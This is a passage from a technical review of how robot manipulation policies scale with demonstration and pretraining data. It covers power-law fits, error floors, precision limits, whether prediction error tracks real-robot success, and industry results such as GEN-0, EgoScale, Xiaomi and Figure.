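| All six points, no floor | 1,191 |
| All six points, floor of 0.005 | about 2,800 |
| All six points, floor of 0.01 | no number is enough |

Small errors would be enough to produce a floor of 0.01. Each mouse trial is worth six points, so that floor equals one lost point in every 17 trials, and Lin and colleagues note that the hand-held grippers introduce small errors. Scores also vary between rounds of testing. A robot trained on the mouse task in 16 places, with one object in each, scored 0.79 in one batch of tests and 0.70 in another. The paper warns against comparing batches because the rooms and starting positions differ, but a useful forecast has to hold across such differences.

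The formula describes fairly well how the robots improved between 1 and 32 pairs, but its estimate of what it would take to get from 0.92 to 0.99 is close to a guess.

### Which kinds of variety help

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Choose What to Manipulate*, ran a similar experiment with robots that had to pick a named item out of clutter and throw it away or hand it over. They trained policies on 1 to 16 kinds of object. Lin and colleagues had used a single sequence of training sets, each containing the one before, so an unlucky choice of early rooms could have shifted the whole curve. Wu and colleagues instead drew five random sets at each size below 16 and tested every policy in 480 trials.

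Their power-law fits had exponents of 0.76 and 0.72, close to the 0.70 that Lin and colleagues found for objects. This agreement is encouraging because the tasks, equipment and policy were different, but the 95% intervals are wide, from about 0.5 to almost 1.

However, of the four curves that Wu and colleagues compared, an exponential fit best on both tasks. A curve with a floor came second, although on one task it barely beat the power law. They conclude that performance levels off, and they criticise the formula used by Lin and colleagues for implying unlimited growth. That criticism seems mistaken, because the formula describes a gap that shrinks towards zero, so the score can never pass 1. If the gap shrinks exponentially towards zero, the score would reach 0.99 with far fewer objects than under a power law. If the gap has a floor, the score might never reach 0.99. Five training-set sizes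 are too few to show which curve is right.

Wu and colleagues also found that changing the method can help more than adding a lot of data. On fetching drinks, a policy given text instructions scored about 48%, while one trained on the same demonstrations but given a box drawn around the right drink scored about 90%.

Lin and colleagues titled one of their findings "Diversity is all you need". In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) replied that whether diversity helps depends on what varies. They pretrained a model on part of AgiBot World, a collection of over a million demonstrations on one type of robot. They then trained it further on four test tasks, including making a sandwich and folding shorts, and scored its attempts from 0 to 1.

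Pretraining on more varied scenes and tasks improved performance. Shi and colleagues compared three pretraining samples, each a tenth of the full collection. A sample from only a tenth of the scenes led to an average score of 0.33, and a sample of the tasks most relevant to the tests led to 0.36. A sample drawn from across the full collection led to 0.46, even though fewer of its recordings contained the skills that the tests required.

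Pretraining data didn't have to come from many kinds of robot. A model pretrained only on data from the AgiBot robot adapted to other robots about as well as one pretrained on data from many robots, and often overtook it when given more data from the new robot. On a real two-armed robot, the AgiBot model averaged 0.43, compared with 0.38 for the multi-robot model. The AgiBot recordings were probably also more consistent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing robots.

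Variety among the human demonstrators hurt performance. People perform the same movement at different speeds, so nearly identical camera images are paired with different actions. When Shi and colleagues adjusted the recordings to even out the speeds, the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, the same gain as from collecting 2.5 times as much pretraining data.

They also measured the effect of quantity alone by enlarging the pretraining sample while keeping its broad mix of tasks. The score rose from 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations to 0.58 with a million. Their fitted exponent is 0.08, which means that halving the gap takes about 5,800 times as much data. One of the four points in this fit is questionable. It is for a model with no pretraining, and because a logarithmic axis cannot show zero, they plotted it at the number of demonstrations used in the later training. Without that point, the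 exponent is about 0.10, and halving the gap takes about a thousand times as much data.

The 0.10 for pretraining isn't directly comparable with the 0.68 for mouse arrangement, because pretraining differs too much from training on a single task. But both studies suggest that a demonstration in a new setting helps far more than another one in a familiar setting.

Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, split variety into separate factors, such as lighting, table texture, camera position and the starting position of the object. They removed the demonstrations that varied one or two factors, put them back in steps, and fitted a power law to see for which factors more data would help. In simulation, 100 extra demonstrations chosen this way brought average success to 67%, compared with 55% when they spread the extra demonstrations evenly.

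Zha and colleagues also made a rare check of a robot scaling curve against results outside the fitted range. A real robot had to open a drawer, put a computer mouse inside and close the drawer. They fitted a curve to the results with 0 to 60 demonstrations that varied the lighting and table texture, and it closely predicted the results with 80 and 160. The extrapolation was short, however, because the full training set, which included demonstrations that varied other factors, grew only from 180 to 280. The robot also had only roughly 15 trials for each policy.

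The predictions became less reliable when extrapolated further. In a simulated peg-insertion task, Zha and colleagues started with 480 demonstrations and added more for the factors that the curves favoured. Success fell from 67% with 20 extra demonstrations to 57% with 500. They suspect that performance had saturated and that the test was noisy, but each policy had thousands of trials, so differences between training runs seem a likelier source of noise than chance in the tests. In either case, a power law can only describe improvement, so it cannot account for this decline.

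### When imitation stops improving

Tasks that need precision, such as inserting a peg, give the clearest evidence of an error floor. In *From Imitation to Refinement*, Ankile, Simeonov and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated arm to pick up a table leg, fit it into its hole and screw it in. With imitation alone, success levelled off at about 80%, even with 100,000 demonstrations.

Other training methods passed that level with much less data. DAgger-style expert corrections raised success to 90% with about 2,000 demonstrations. Ankile and colleagues then kept a policy trained on just 50 demonstrations and added a small second policy, which learned by practice, through reinforcement learning, to correct each movement as it happened. Together the two policies succeeded 98% of the time.

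The imitation method, rather than the task, therefore limited success to 80%. Ankile and colleagues blame compounding errors and action chunking, in which the robot commits to its next eight movements and can't react if the leg catches on the edge of the hole halfway through. The remedy has its own drawbacks, since the robot practised in a simulator that supplied the exact position of every part. But extending a curve fitted to the imitation results would have given a wrong forecast, because more demonstrations would not have reached 98% and a different method did so with almost none.

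### How tolerance changes the exponent

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, varied the precision that a task requires. Like Lin and colleagues, they had found that action-prediction error does not always track success, so they counted successes, which is easy in simulation. They trained more than 100 policies on three simulated tasks. The first was to put a square peg into a hole with a clearance of 4 to 10 millimetres. The second was to stack one slender block on another, where the tolerance is half the width of the block's base, again 4 to 10 millimetres. The third was to roll a ball through a circle with a radius of 35 to 200 millimetres.

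The first of their two formulas is a power law for the failure rate at a fixed tolerance:

log(1 − success rate) = −α × log(N) + b

N is the number of demonstrations, and b is a constant. The exponents for the first two tasks depend heavily on the tolerance.

| Tolerance | Peg: exponent | Peg: data to halve failures | Stacking: exponent | Stacking: data to halve failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times | 0.26 | 14 times |
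| 7 mm | 0.58 | 3.3 times | 0.16 | 76 times |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 4.1 times | 0.12 | about 320 times |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 7.2 times | 0.11 | about 550 times |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 38 times | 0.06 | about 100,000 times |

Ball rolling followed the same pattern. The exponent fell from 0.50 for the largest circle to 0.07 for the smallest, so halving failures takes 4 times the data for the largest circle and about 20,000 times for the smallest.

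The largest multiples are very uncertain. An exponent printed as 0.06 could be anything from 0.055 to 0.065, so rounding alone means the multiple for the hardest stacking case could be anywhere from about 43,000 to 300,000. Each point on the curves comes from a single training run, because a run took about 20 hours on a high-end processor. Xu and colleagues scored each run by averaging its three best test results, which makes every policy look slightly better than it was. These weaknesses make the individual exponents less certain, but they could hardly produce such a steady decline on all three tasks.

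The decline in the exponent greatly increases the data needed for long jobs. The 20-stage job in the previous section required the failure rate per stage to fall fiftyfold, which takes about 230 times as much data with an exponent of 0.72 and nearly a billion times as much with an exponent of 0.19. The two cases use the same robot and learning method and differ only by six millimetres of clearance.

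In ball rolling, extra data made little consistent difference to success with the standard network, and a power law accounted for only 22% of the variation (R² = 0.22). With a larger network, it accounted for 99%. A flat curve can therefore mean that the model is too small to use the data. But a larger network doesn't always help, since Lin and colleagues found that enlarging the part that generates movements did nothing for pouring.

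### The limit precision

The second formula from Xu and colleagues fixes the success rate and gives the number of demonstrations needed at each tolerance P:

log(N) = m / (P − c) + n

The constants m and n depend on the task and the chosen success rate. The constant c is the limit precision, the tolerance at which the data requirement becomes infinite. As P shrinks towards c, the denominator approaches zero and N grows faster than exponentially.

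For the peg task at 50% success, the published constants are m = 8.59, n = 7.62 and c = 2.35 millimetres. The formula gives about 430 demonstrations at 10 millimetres, 1,900 at 5 and 7,300 at 4. At 3 millimetres it gives about 1.9 million, and at 2.35 no number of demonstrations is enough. Xu and colleagues ran no tests below 4 millimetres, so the steepest part of the curve is extrapolated.

They regard c as a property of the whole system, including its cameras and training examples, and tested this by changing one part at a time.

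| Peg insertion system | Limit precision c |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.35 mm |
| Without the wrist camera | 3.85 mm |
| Clearer demonstrations | 1.27 mm |
| Less variation in the scene | 1.00 mm |

The camera result makes sense because a fixed camera has a poor view of a peg at the edge of a hole. The demonstration result is more surprising. In the baseline, a scripted program made two extra alignment movements at the entrance before inserting the peg, and at 5 millimetres it succeeded about 98% of the time. Another program inserted the peg directly and succeeded only about half the time. When Xu and colleagues trained only on its successes, the limit fell to 1.27 millimetres.

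Their explanation is that the cautious demonstrations were ambiguous. A peg held at the entrance looks the same before and after an alignment movement, but the right next action is different, and the policy has little memory to help it tell the two apart. Lin and colleagues had the same problem with pouring. Their robot had trouble distinguishing between being about to pour and having just finished until they gave it an extra image from a quarter of a second earlier. The speed differences that Shi and colleagues removed created a similar ambiguity. In all three cases, the robot improved a good deal without extra demonstrations.

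### How far to trust the second formula

Xu and colleagues don't give the base of their logarithms, but base 2 is the only common choice that gives plausible failure rates with their constants. For a 10-millimetre peg, the formula gives a failure rate of 74% with 200 demonstrations and 14% with 2,000 if the base is 2. With natural logarithms, it would give 111% with 1,000 demonstrations.

Read this way, the two formulas agree fairly well. For a 4-millimetre peg at 50% success, the first gives about 5,300 demonstrations and the second about 7,300. For 4-millimetre stacking, they give about 6 million and 9 million. With natural logarithms, the two results for the peg task would differ by a factor of eight.

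This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Xu and colleagues fitted the second formula mostly to data requirements they had calculated from the first, not measured. The training-set sizes they mention run from 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, and more than half of the requirements for the peg task are above that range. By the first formula, 90% success with a 4-millimetre peg would take tens of millions of demonstrations, and 70% success at 4-millimetre stacking would take billions. The second formula fits these numbers almost perfectly, with R² above 0.96 throughout, but this mostly shows that it approximates the first formula well. If more data can't reduce the failure rate below some floor, both formulas will be wrong in the same range.

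The table-leg experiment gives a reason to expect a floor. Ankile and colleagues used up to 100,000 demonstrations, 50 times the largest number that Xu and colleagues mention, and by then imitation had stopped improving, well short of perfect success. The two studies used different tasks and policies, so this doesn't refute Xu and colleagues' results. Within the range it measured, *The Curse of Precision* reliably shows that tighter tolerances make extra data less effective, and that better cameras or clearer examples can partly compensate. The exact value of c, and the claim that data requirements become infinite there, still need to be tested at smaller tolerances and on physical robots.

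### From one task to many

Lin and colleagues found that repeated demonstrations soon stop helping, while Xu and colleagues found a power law in the number of demonstrations. The two results are probably consistent. In Xu and colleagues' peg simulation, software varied the positions, angles and sizes of the objects, so each demonstration was slightly different, and the tests used the same range of variation. Lin and colleagues repeatedly recorded the same bottle in the same room, then tested the robot somewhere else. On this reading, performance in both studies depends on how many new situations relevant to the test the demonstrations cover.

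Single-task experiments are good at isolating causes like this because they hold other conditions constant. They can separate the effect of a new room from that of another hundred demonstrations, or trace a poor result to a missing camera. They can also give a data collector a usable plan for a similar task.

These experiments are much less useful for estimating how a different task will scale. The exponent for peg insertion alone ranges from 0.19 to 0.72, depending on the clearance. The choice of tasks matters too. Lin and colleagues avoided opening drawers because a large moving object in front of the camera disrupts the software that tracks the gripper, and they expect more dexterous tasks to need more than 50 demonstrations per place. *Physical AI (2026)*, a survey of the field, lists their result as a rough power law for single tasks only, and argues that standard scaling studies rest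 on assumptions that physical data do not meet.

These experiments also can't show how much data a general-purpose robot would need. At 32 places and 50 demonstrations per place, one task takes 1,600 demonstrations. A thousand tasks learned separately would take 1.6 million, which is more than all of AgiBot World but feasible for a large company to collect. The total could be much lower if learning to pour also helps a robot to stack and fold, or far higher if many of the tasks need millimetre precision. Measuring how much tasks help one another requires training a single model on many of them at once.

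## Pretraining studies that measure prediction error

Testing a model that has learned many tasks is expensive because each version needs repeated robot trials on every task. Several large pretraining projects have therefore fitted their scaling curves to action-prediction error and used fewer robot trials to check that lower error goes with better performance.

### GEN-0

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) introduced a family of models trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company later said that the recordings came from people wearing low-cost devices, not from robots.

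To measure what this data was worth, Generalist pretrained models on different amounts of it, then trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks at once, including building with Lego and packing fast food. Prediction error fell on all 16 as the pretraining data grew. With the later training held fixed, the company fitted a power law to the error on a given task set:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the error on held-out recordings of the task, D is the number of movement recordings used in pretraining, and D_c is a constant. This is the basic power law without an error floor, written slightly differently.

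Generalist did not publish D_c or α. Without α, nobody outside the company can work out how much adding data would help. The company says it uses the law to advise partners on how much data their tasks need.

Generalist also reports blind comparisons on real robots, in which average success rose with the amount of pretraining data. These models had only 5.6 hours of further training data for the tasks. The company did not list success rates for individual tasks, though it reports a peak of 99% "in certain cases" when it used much more task data. Generalist is describing its own product, and other researchers can't refit the curve without the underlying numbers.

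Generalist's *GEN-1* (April 2026) reported a few of the missing success rates. GEN-0 succeeded in 50% of attempts at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, 81% at folding boxes and 62% at packing phones. Without pretraining, the same design succeeded in 2%, 13% and 42%. Pretraining removed more than three quarters of the failures on boxes but only about a third of those on phones. These figures compare full pretraining with none, so they don't show how success changed with intermediate amounts. GEN-1 reached 99% on all three tasks with nearly twice the data, but Generalist also changed the training methods and added reinforcement learning.

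Generalist's results suggest that prediction error isn't enough to choose between models. It compared models pretrained on eight different datasets, and their errors on dexterous tasks differed by less than 5%. It also measured reverse KL divergence, which penalises a model for proposing movements unlike the recorded one. On industrial tasks, the model with the highest prediction error had the lowest divergence. Generalist says a model with this combination can be a good starting point for reinforcement learning.

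### EgoScale and its near-perfect fit

Zheng and colleagues at NVIDIA did publish the constants of their scaling law. For EgoScale (February 2026), they pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video. They recorded the lowest error each model reached on held-out human recordings, because models trained on little data got worse if training went on too long.

Their log-linear fit, error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D), has an R² of 0.9983 on the five errors. They then trained each model on robot demonstrations of the test tasks, without the bridging stage they used elsewhere. The average progress score, which they call task completion, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

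Even if D is read as thousands of hours, the formula gives zero error at about three million hours, but a perfect model would still miss the recorded movements slightly. People reach for the same cup along slightly different paths, and the software that estimates hand positions from video makes mistakes.

A high R² shows only that the curve fits the measured points, and other curves fit them almost as well. The table compares the published fit with two power laws fitted to five error values calculated from the published formula. Both power laws have an R² above 0.99 against those values.

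| Curve | Error at 20,000 hours | At 100,000 hours | At 1 million hours | At 3 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear, as published | 0.0150 | 0.0102 | 0.0033 | 0 |
| Power law, no floor | 0.0152 | 0.0118 | 0.0083 | 0.0070 |
| Power law, floor of 0.005 | 0.0153 | 0.0123 | 0.0095 | 0.0085 |

The three curves are nearly identical at 20,000 hours, but at a million hours the two power laws give 2.5 to 3 times the error of the published fit. At least one collection of human video, HumanNet, is already that large. The published line may fit the real measurements slightly better than the alternatives, but five points over a twentyfold range can't show which curve the error will follow beyond that range.

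Rounding alone makes the extrapolation very uncertain. The slope of 0.003 is given to one significant figure, so the unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.0035. When rounding in both constants is taken into account, the error could reach zero anywhere between about 0.8 million and 18 million hours.

Extrapolating from the progress scores is equally doubtful. The average rose by about 0.09 with each doubling of the data, and at that rate the robot would complete every attempt perfectly at around 170,000 hours of data. Zheng and colleagues say they do not extrapolate beyond the measured range, although they think the trend leaves substantial room for improvement.

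### Similar curves in later studies

Other groups have found curves of the same shape. *Motus2* (2026) reports a roughly log-linear fall in error across four datasets of human video from paired cameras, ranging from 2,000 to 20,000 hours. *UniWAM* (2026) reports a log-linear fit for combined robot and human data, with an R² of about 0.983. *λ₀* (2026) presents similar fits only as descriptions of the measured range, which seems the right way to read all these curves.

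A fast improvement in predicting human hands may, however, overstate what a robot gains. Zheng and colleagues measured error on recordings of people, and it fell by about 37% as the data grew twentyfold. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) instead measured error on robot recordings, after training each model on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. Going from 100 to 5,000 hours of human video lowered the error by 16% on familiar tasks and 13% on new ones. The log-linear fits were also looser, with R² values of 0.86 and 0.94. The two studies used different models, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable.

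When Ma and colleagues pretrained on robot data instead of the same number of hours of human video, error on new tasks soon stopped falling. They attribute this to the narrow range of places and activities in robot datasets.

Average error over all movements can also hide which movements a model fails to learn. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours. They tested a vision-language-action model and a world-action model, which also predicts future video. Wrist position error fell by 10% to 20%, depending on the model and the robot dataset, but errors in wrist rotation and fingertip position did not fall consistently. The researchers suspect that hand tracking is too inaccurate to capture small movements and that human and robot hands need different adjustments during contact. More human video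 of this kind may therefore help a robot reach for a bottle but not help it much to unscrew the cap.

Success in simulation also rose only slightly with the hundredfold increase, from 38.3% to 43.8% for the vision-language-action model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the other model. Each figure comes from 240 trials, so either gain could be due to chance.

The coefficients of a scaling law fitted in one project are unlikely to carry over to another. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* found power laws in imitation learning, but their coefficients depended heavily on the task, the model design and how the model divides its inputs into units.

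### Does action error predict success?

These curves can forecast robot performance only if lower error means better performance. Zheng and colleagues found that error closely tracked progress scores, and *UniWAM* and Generalist report a similar relationship. In *UniWAM*, average completion rose from 0.35 to 0.67 as pretraining grew from 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data.

Lin and colleagues found that lower prediction error did not always mean a higher robot score. When they varied places and objects together for the pouring task, error and score had a correlation of −0.98, close to the ideal of −1. When they varied only the objects, the correlation was −0.73, and error rose when they increased the number of training objects to 16. They also compared ordinary training with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. LoRA had a lower error (0.0049 against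 0.006) but also a lower robot score (0.72 against 0.90). Xu and colleagues rejected prediction error as a measure for the same reason but gave no figures.

Two 2026 studies tested the question more directly. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Simon Cowling trained four widely used kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations to make a cheap robot arm pick a green ball from among red ones and drop it in a basket. He compared the error of 82 trained policies with the results of 930 robot trials. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on the study by Lin and colleagues, compared 27 policies on a simulated benchmark of 49 tasks.

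The table gives the correlation between error and performance in several comparisons. A value near −1 means that lower error reliably goes with better performance, and a positive value means that lower error tends to go with worse performance.

| Source | What varied | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Places and objects | −0.98 |
| Lin and colleagues | Objects only | −0.73 |
| Huang and colleagues | Length of training | −1.00 |
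| Huang and colleagues | Amount of data | +0.90 |
| Cowling | Amount of data and random seed, one kind of policy (ACT) | −0.88 |
| Cowling | Random seed only, same kind of policy | +0.28 |
| Cowling | Kind of policy or preparation of the data, 200 demonstrations | +0.90 |

These results could be consistent if error is a good guide when only the amount of data changes, but a poor one when training methods or kinds of model differ. That would explain the LoRA results and most of Cowling's. It also fits the SIMPLER study, which, according to *Physical AI*, compared six models for Google's robots and found an average correlation of only about −0.31. Zheng and colleagues used one recipe throughout, so they could have found close agreement even if error is unreliable in other comparisons.

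But this explanation doesn't cover every case. Lin and colleagues used the same recipe throughout the series in which error rose at 16 objects, and Huang and colleagues changed only the amount of data in the comparison where error was misleading.

A correlation across dataset sizes is also weaker evidence than it looks. More data usually lowers error and improves performance, so the two will be correlated even if error adds no information beyond dataset size. Cowling simulated this case and got correlations about as strong as the real ones. Lower error did not go with higher success among policies trained on the same demonstrations with different random seeds. Those policies differed little in error and most had only ten robot trials each, so he could easily have missed a weak relationship. The objection about dataset size also applies to the five points in EgoScale. Zheng and colleagues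 do not report whether models with lower error do better on the robot when the number of training hours is the same.

Averaging over tasks could plausibly also make the relationship look more regular. EgoScale and GEN-0 both report average performance, while Lin and colleagues looked at one task at a time. But Huang and colleagues used 49 tasks and still got +0.90 when they varied the data.

The bigger problem may be that ordinary error is averaged over every moment of a demonstration and mostly reflects moments that don't affect the outcome. Huang and colleagues had a vision-language model mark the moments that decide the outcome, such as a grasp or an insertion, then calculated error only there, allowing for small differences in timing. Across all 27 policies, the rank correlation between error and success strengthened from −0.61 to −0.87. When only the amount of data varied, it changed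 from +0.90 to −0.70.

Small samples could explain some of the disagreement. When five policies are ranked at random, a rank correlation of at least 0.9, positive or negative, occurs one time in twelve. Huang and colleagues used only five dataset sizes, so their reversed result is a reason for caution but little more.

In Cowling's study, Diffusion Policy had the lowest prediction error of all the policies but succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials, a failure that chance can't explain. In 96% of its trials, the arm never left its resting position. The demonstrations included a pause before the person moved, and the policy had apparently learned to stay still. Testing prediction error on held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the person in them always starts moving eventually. When Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 5% to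 49%, although prediction error did not improve.

Cowling also compared the prediction errors of two pretrained models, SmolVLA and π0.5, over the same length of predicted movement. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but their success rates were 38% and 73%. Among trials in which the arm started moving, the success rates were 71% and 73%. In this case, error was a reasonable guide to success once the arm started moving, but not to whether it would start.

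Researchers also use "validation loss" to mean different things. Many policies learn by removing artificial noise from recorded movements, and their training loss measures how well they remove the noise rather than how accurate the final movement is. Cowling found that this loss on held-out demonstrations rose two- to fivefold during training while the error of the final movements stayed level or fell. Zheng and colleagues measured the error of the final movements, but Ma and colleagues used the training loss, so their curves don't measure quite the same thing.

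Precision tasks may need a measure other than validation loss. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 281 policies to grasp a network cable and plug it in, and ran about 1,700 robot trials. They found no consistent relationship between validation loss and success. Of 67 measures calculated from recordings, only five reliably tracked insertion success, and only within one family of policies. All five described how smooth and direct the predicted path was.

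On this evidence, action-prediction error is useful for monitoring training and can describe how one training recipe improves with data, but it can't replace robot trials in a forecast of success. Converting error into a success rate requires measuring both on the task in question, and the conversion may stop working when the recipe changes.

### Reported jumps

Smooth curves would also be less useful if ability appeared suddenly at some scale. Generalist describes a "phase transition" in GEN-0. Its 1-billion-parameter models stopped learning from new data early in training, which it calls ossification, while its 6- and 7-billion-parameter models kept improving.

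A scaling law can explain a small model's plateau without a phase transition. In the formula that Hoffmann's group popularised for language models, each model size has its own error floor, and smaller models have higher ones. As the data grows, a small model levels off near its floor while a larger one keeps improving. Generalist's chart compares three sizes on one withheld task, with nothing between 1 and 6 billion parameters, so it can't show whether the change with model size is sudden.

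There is also no good evidence that all robot models must reach the same size. Yuan and colleagues found that adding human video improved vision-language-action models by similar amounts whether their backbones had 4 or 8 billion parameters. Their world-action model improved with a 14-billion-parameter backbone but struggled with a 5-billion-parameter one. Those two backbones came from different releases, so size may not be the only cause of the difference.

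A second reported jump concerns the variety of the pretraining data. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence studied when a robot can learn from video of people. In one task, robot demonstrations showed eggs going into cartons, but only the human videos showed how to sort them by colour. Adding the videos to the training of a fully pretrained model raised sorting accuracy from 57% to 78%. Success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home rose from 32% to 71%.

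Kareer and colleagues then repeated the experiment, changing how varied the pretraining data was. They used 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the scene-task combinations in their data from the target types of robot, and finally added data from other robots. Human video didn't help at 0% or 25%, but it clearly helped at 75% and 100%, and helped more with the data from other robots. They conclude that transfer emerges once diversity passes "a critical threshold".

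The experiment is good evidence that human video becomes more useful after broader pretraining, but much weaker evidence that the benefit jumps suddenly at some level of pretraining. It covered only six levels of pretraining and four tasks, and the gains began at different points on different tasks. On tidying a dresser, human video brought no gain up to the 50% level and may have done harm. Two of the tasks had pass-or-fail scores, which can hide early progress. Kareer and colleagues also found that the model's internal representations of human and robot data overlapped more as diversity increased, which suggests gradual change. A smooth but steep curve would produce much the same results. To tell the difference, researchers would need more levels between 25% and 75%, a finer measure of performance and repeated training runs.

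*UniWAM* reports a similar reversal, with human video reducing performance when the pretraining dataset was small. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) also refers to a threshold, past which a model can learn a simple task from a single demonstration. GEN-1.5 succeeded in 59% of attempts across ten such tasks. But Generalist says the number of training steps needed to learn a new task fell from hundreds to tens to one as pretraining continued, which sounds more like steady improvement than a jump. The company changed the model's design and training methods along the way, so more data was not the only possible cause.

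A forecast can be wrong even when change is gradual if the measurements stop too early. Kareer and colleagues saw no benefit from human video at 0% and 25% diversity, and a curve fitted only to those results would have predicted no benefit at 100%.

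## Pretraining studies that measure success on real robots

Studies that count completed tasks don't have to infer performance from prediction error, which is a doubtful inference. But robot trials are slow, so the curves in these studies have few points, some of them based on very few trials.

### Three rising curves

The most detailed results come from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. Guo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, describe a vision-language-action model trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings made with hand-held grippers. For their scaling experiment, they used only about 20,000 hours to save computation, and pretrained a 5-billion-parameter model on an eighth, a quarter, half or all of that data. They then gave every version the same further training on robot data and tested it on storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa.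 The further training covered these tasks, but the rooms and objects in the tests were new.

Without action pretraining, a version that started from a model of images and text succeeded in 26% of trials. Success rose to 53% with an eighth of the pretraining data, about 69% with half and 75% with all of it. Between no action pretraining and the full data, success at shoe storage rose from zero to 75%. The average for the other three tasks rose from about 35% to 75%, if all four tasks count equally.

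Larger models also did better. When trained on all 20,000 hours of data, versions with about 2.6, 5 and 10 billion parameters succeeded in 61%, 75% and 79% of trials. The smallest model trained on all the data did worse than the middle one trained on half. Model size affected prediction error much less than the amount of data did, but the two had similar effects on success rates. A formula that converts error into success across dataset sizes might therefore be wrong across model sizes.

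Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, ran a similar experiment with LingBot-VLA, a model from the company Robbyant. They increased the data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours of people steering nine types of two-armed robot. On 25 tasks and three types of robot, both success and progress rose with the data. They call this a scaling law but published the curves only as charts, without an equation.

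*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, from the company GigaAI, varied the amount of human video instead. The team pretrained on 0, 1,958, 3,915, 5,873 and 7,831 hours of it, each set containing the one before, and added the same 346 hours of robot recordings every time. The robot then tried to organise a tabletop, deal cards, prepare fruit juice and pick up eggs, 20 times each. The success rate rose with each increase in human video, from 50% with none to 65% with all of it.

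Three companies using three kinds of data found that real robots performed better with more pretraining data. Their agreement is good evidence that more data helps, but the size of the effect is much less certain, partly because the companies designed their experiments differently.

### What the experiments held fixed

Xiaomi's models overfitted on the two smaller datasets. Their error on held-out recordings fell and then rose as training continued. Guo and colleagues stopped those runs early, so the models with less data also had less training.

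GigaAI trained every model for the same number of steps, repeating the smaller datasets as often as necessary. If this repetition caused overfitting, the models with little data did worse than they could have, and the curve looks steeper than it should. Both GigaAI's and Xiaomi's methods are defensible, but their slopes measure different things. Xiaomi's comes closer to measuring how good a model each amount of data can produce, while GigaAI's measures how much extra variety helps for the same amount of training.

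GigaAI also kept the final robot demonstrations fixed. With all the human video but only a quarter of those demonstrations, success was 40% instead of 65%, a larger gap than the one between no human video and 7,831 hours of it. Without the movement labels on the video, success was 52.5%. The curve therefore applies to human video labelled in this way, for a robot that already has this many demonstrations.

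Wu, Lu and colleagues don't explain how they chose their smaller datasets. If the larger ones also contained more types of robot or more tasks, variety increased along with hours of data. The mix of robots could matter by itself. They say a competing model from NVIDIA did unusually well on one robot because the model's pretraining included a large amount of data from that robot.

The tests also differed in difficulty. Xiaomi's robots worked in unfamiliar rooms, while Wu, Lu and colleagues ran their main benchmark on the same individual robots that had recorded the demonstrations, with standard objects and matching conditions. This second approach makes comparisons between models cleaner but gives less evidence of how a robot would perform in an unfamiliar home.

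All three companies chose their own tasks and scored their own models. Wu, Lu and colleagues call their 25 tasks "representative" of a set of 100 but don't explain how they chose them. They do state their scoring rules. A robot had three minutes to finish, a trial ended after three failed steps in a row, and the models ran in random order. Xiaomi and GigaAI don't say whether their scorers knew which model they were watching. Lin and colleagues kept this information from their scorers.

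### Figure's six-fold rise

In September 2026, Figure announced a much larger effect. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the company's humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without its dataset of human behaviour. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app that collects this data from people. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore Success* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that users upload about 35 minutes of recordings every second, which is about 50,000 hours a day.

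*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from Tencent's technology desk (腾讯科技), describes the three chores in Figure's test: tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. To pass the tidying task, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. Partial completion earned no credit, and a single safety intervention counted as failure. The two models had the same design, training settings and task demonstrations. Figure called the test "zero-shot" because the homes and objects were new, but the robots had already learned the chores from demonstrations recorded elsewhere.

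The Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿), in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), gives the count as 237 successes in 420 trials and says the evaluation was blind. But evaluators could fairly easily recognise a robot that fails nine times in ten. The article also reports that no single test chore made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data. That can still be a lot of practice, since 1.9% of one day's uploads is more than 900 hours.

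The comparison probably overstates what the human recordings add to a typical robot model. Both of Figure's models started from random values, so the one without Index had to learn visual features from the chore demonstrations alone. Most developers start from a model already trained on web images, and Lin and colleagues' pouring robot hardly worked without one. Some of the gain from 9% to 56% may therefore come from general visual learning that web images could also have provided.

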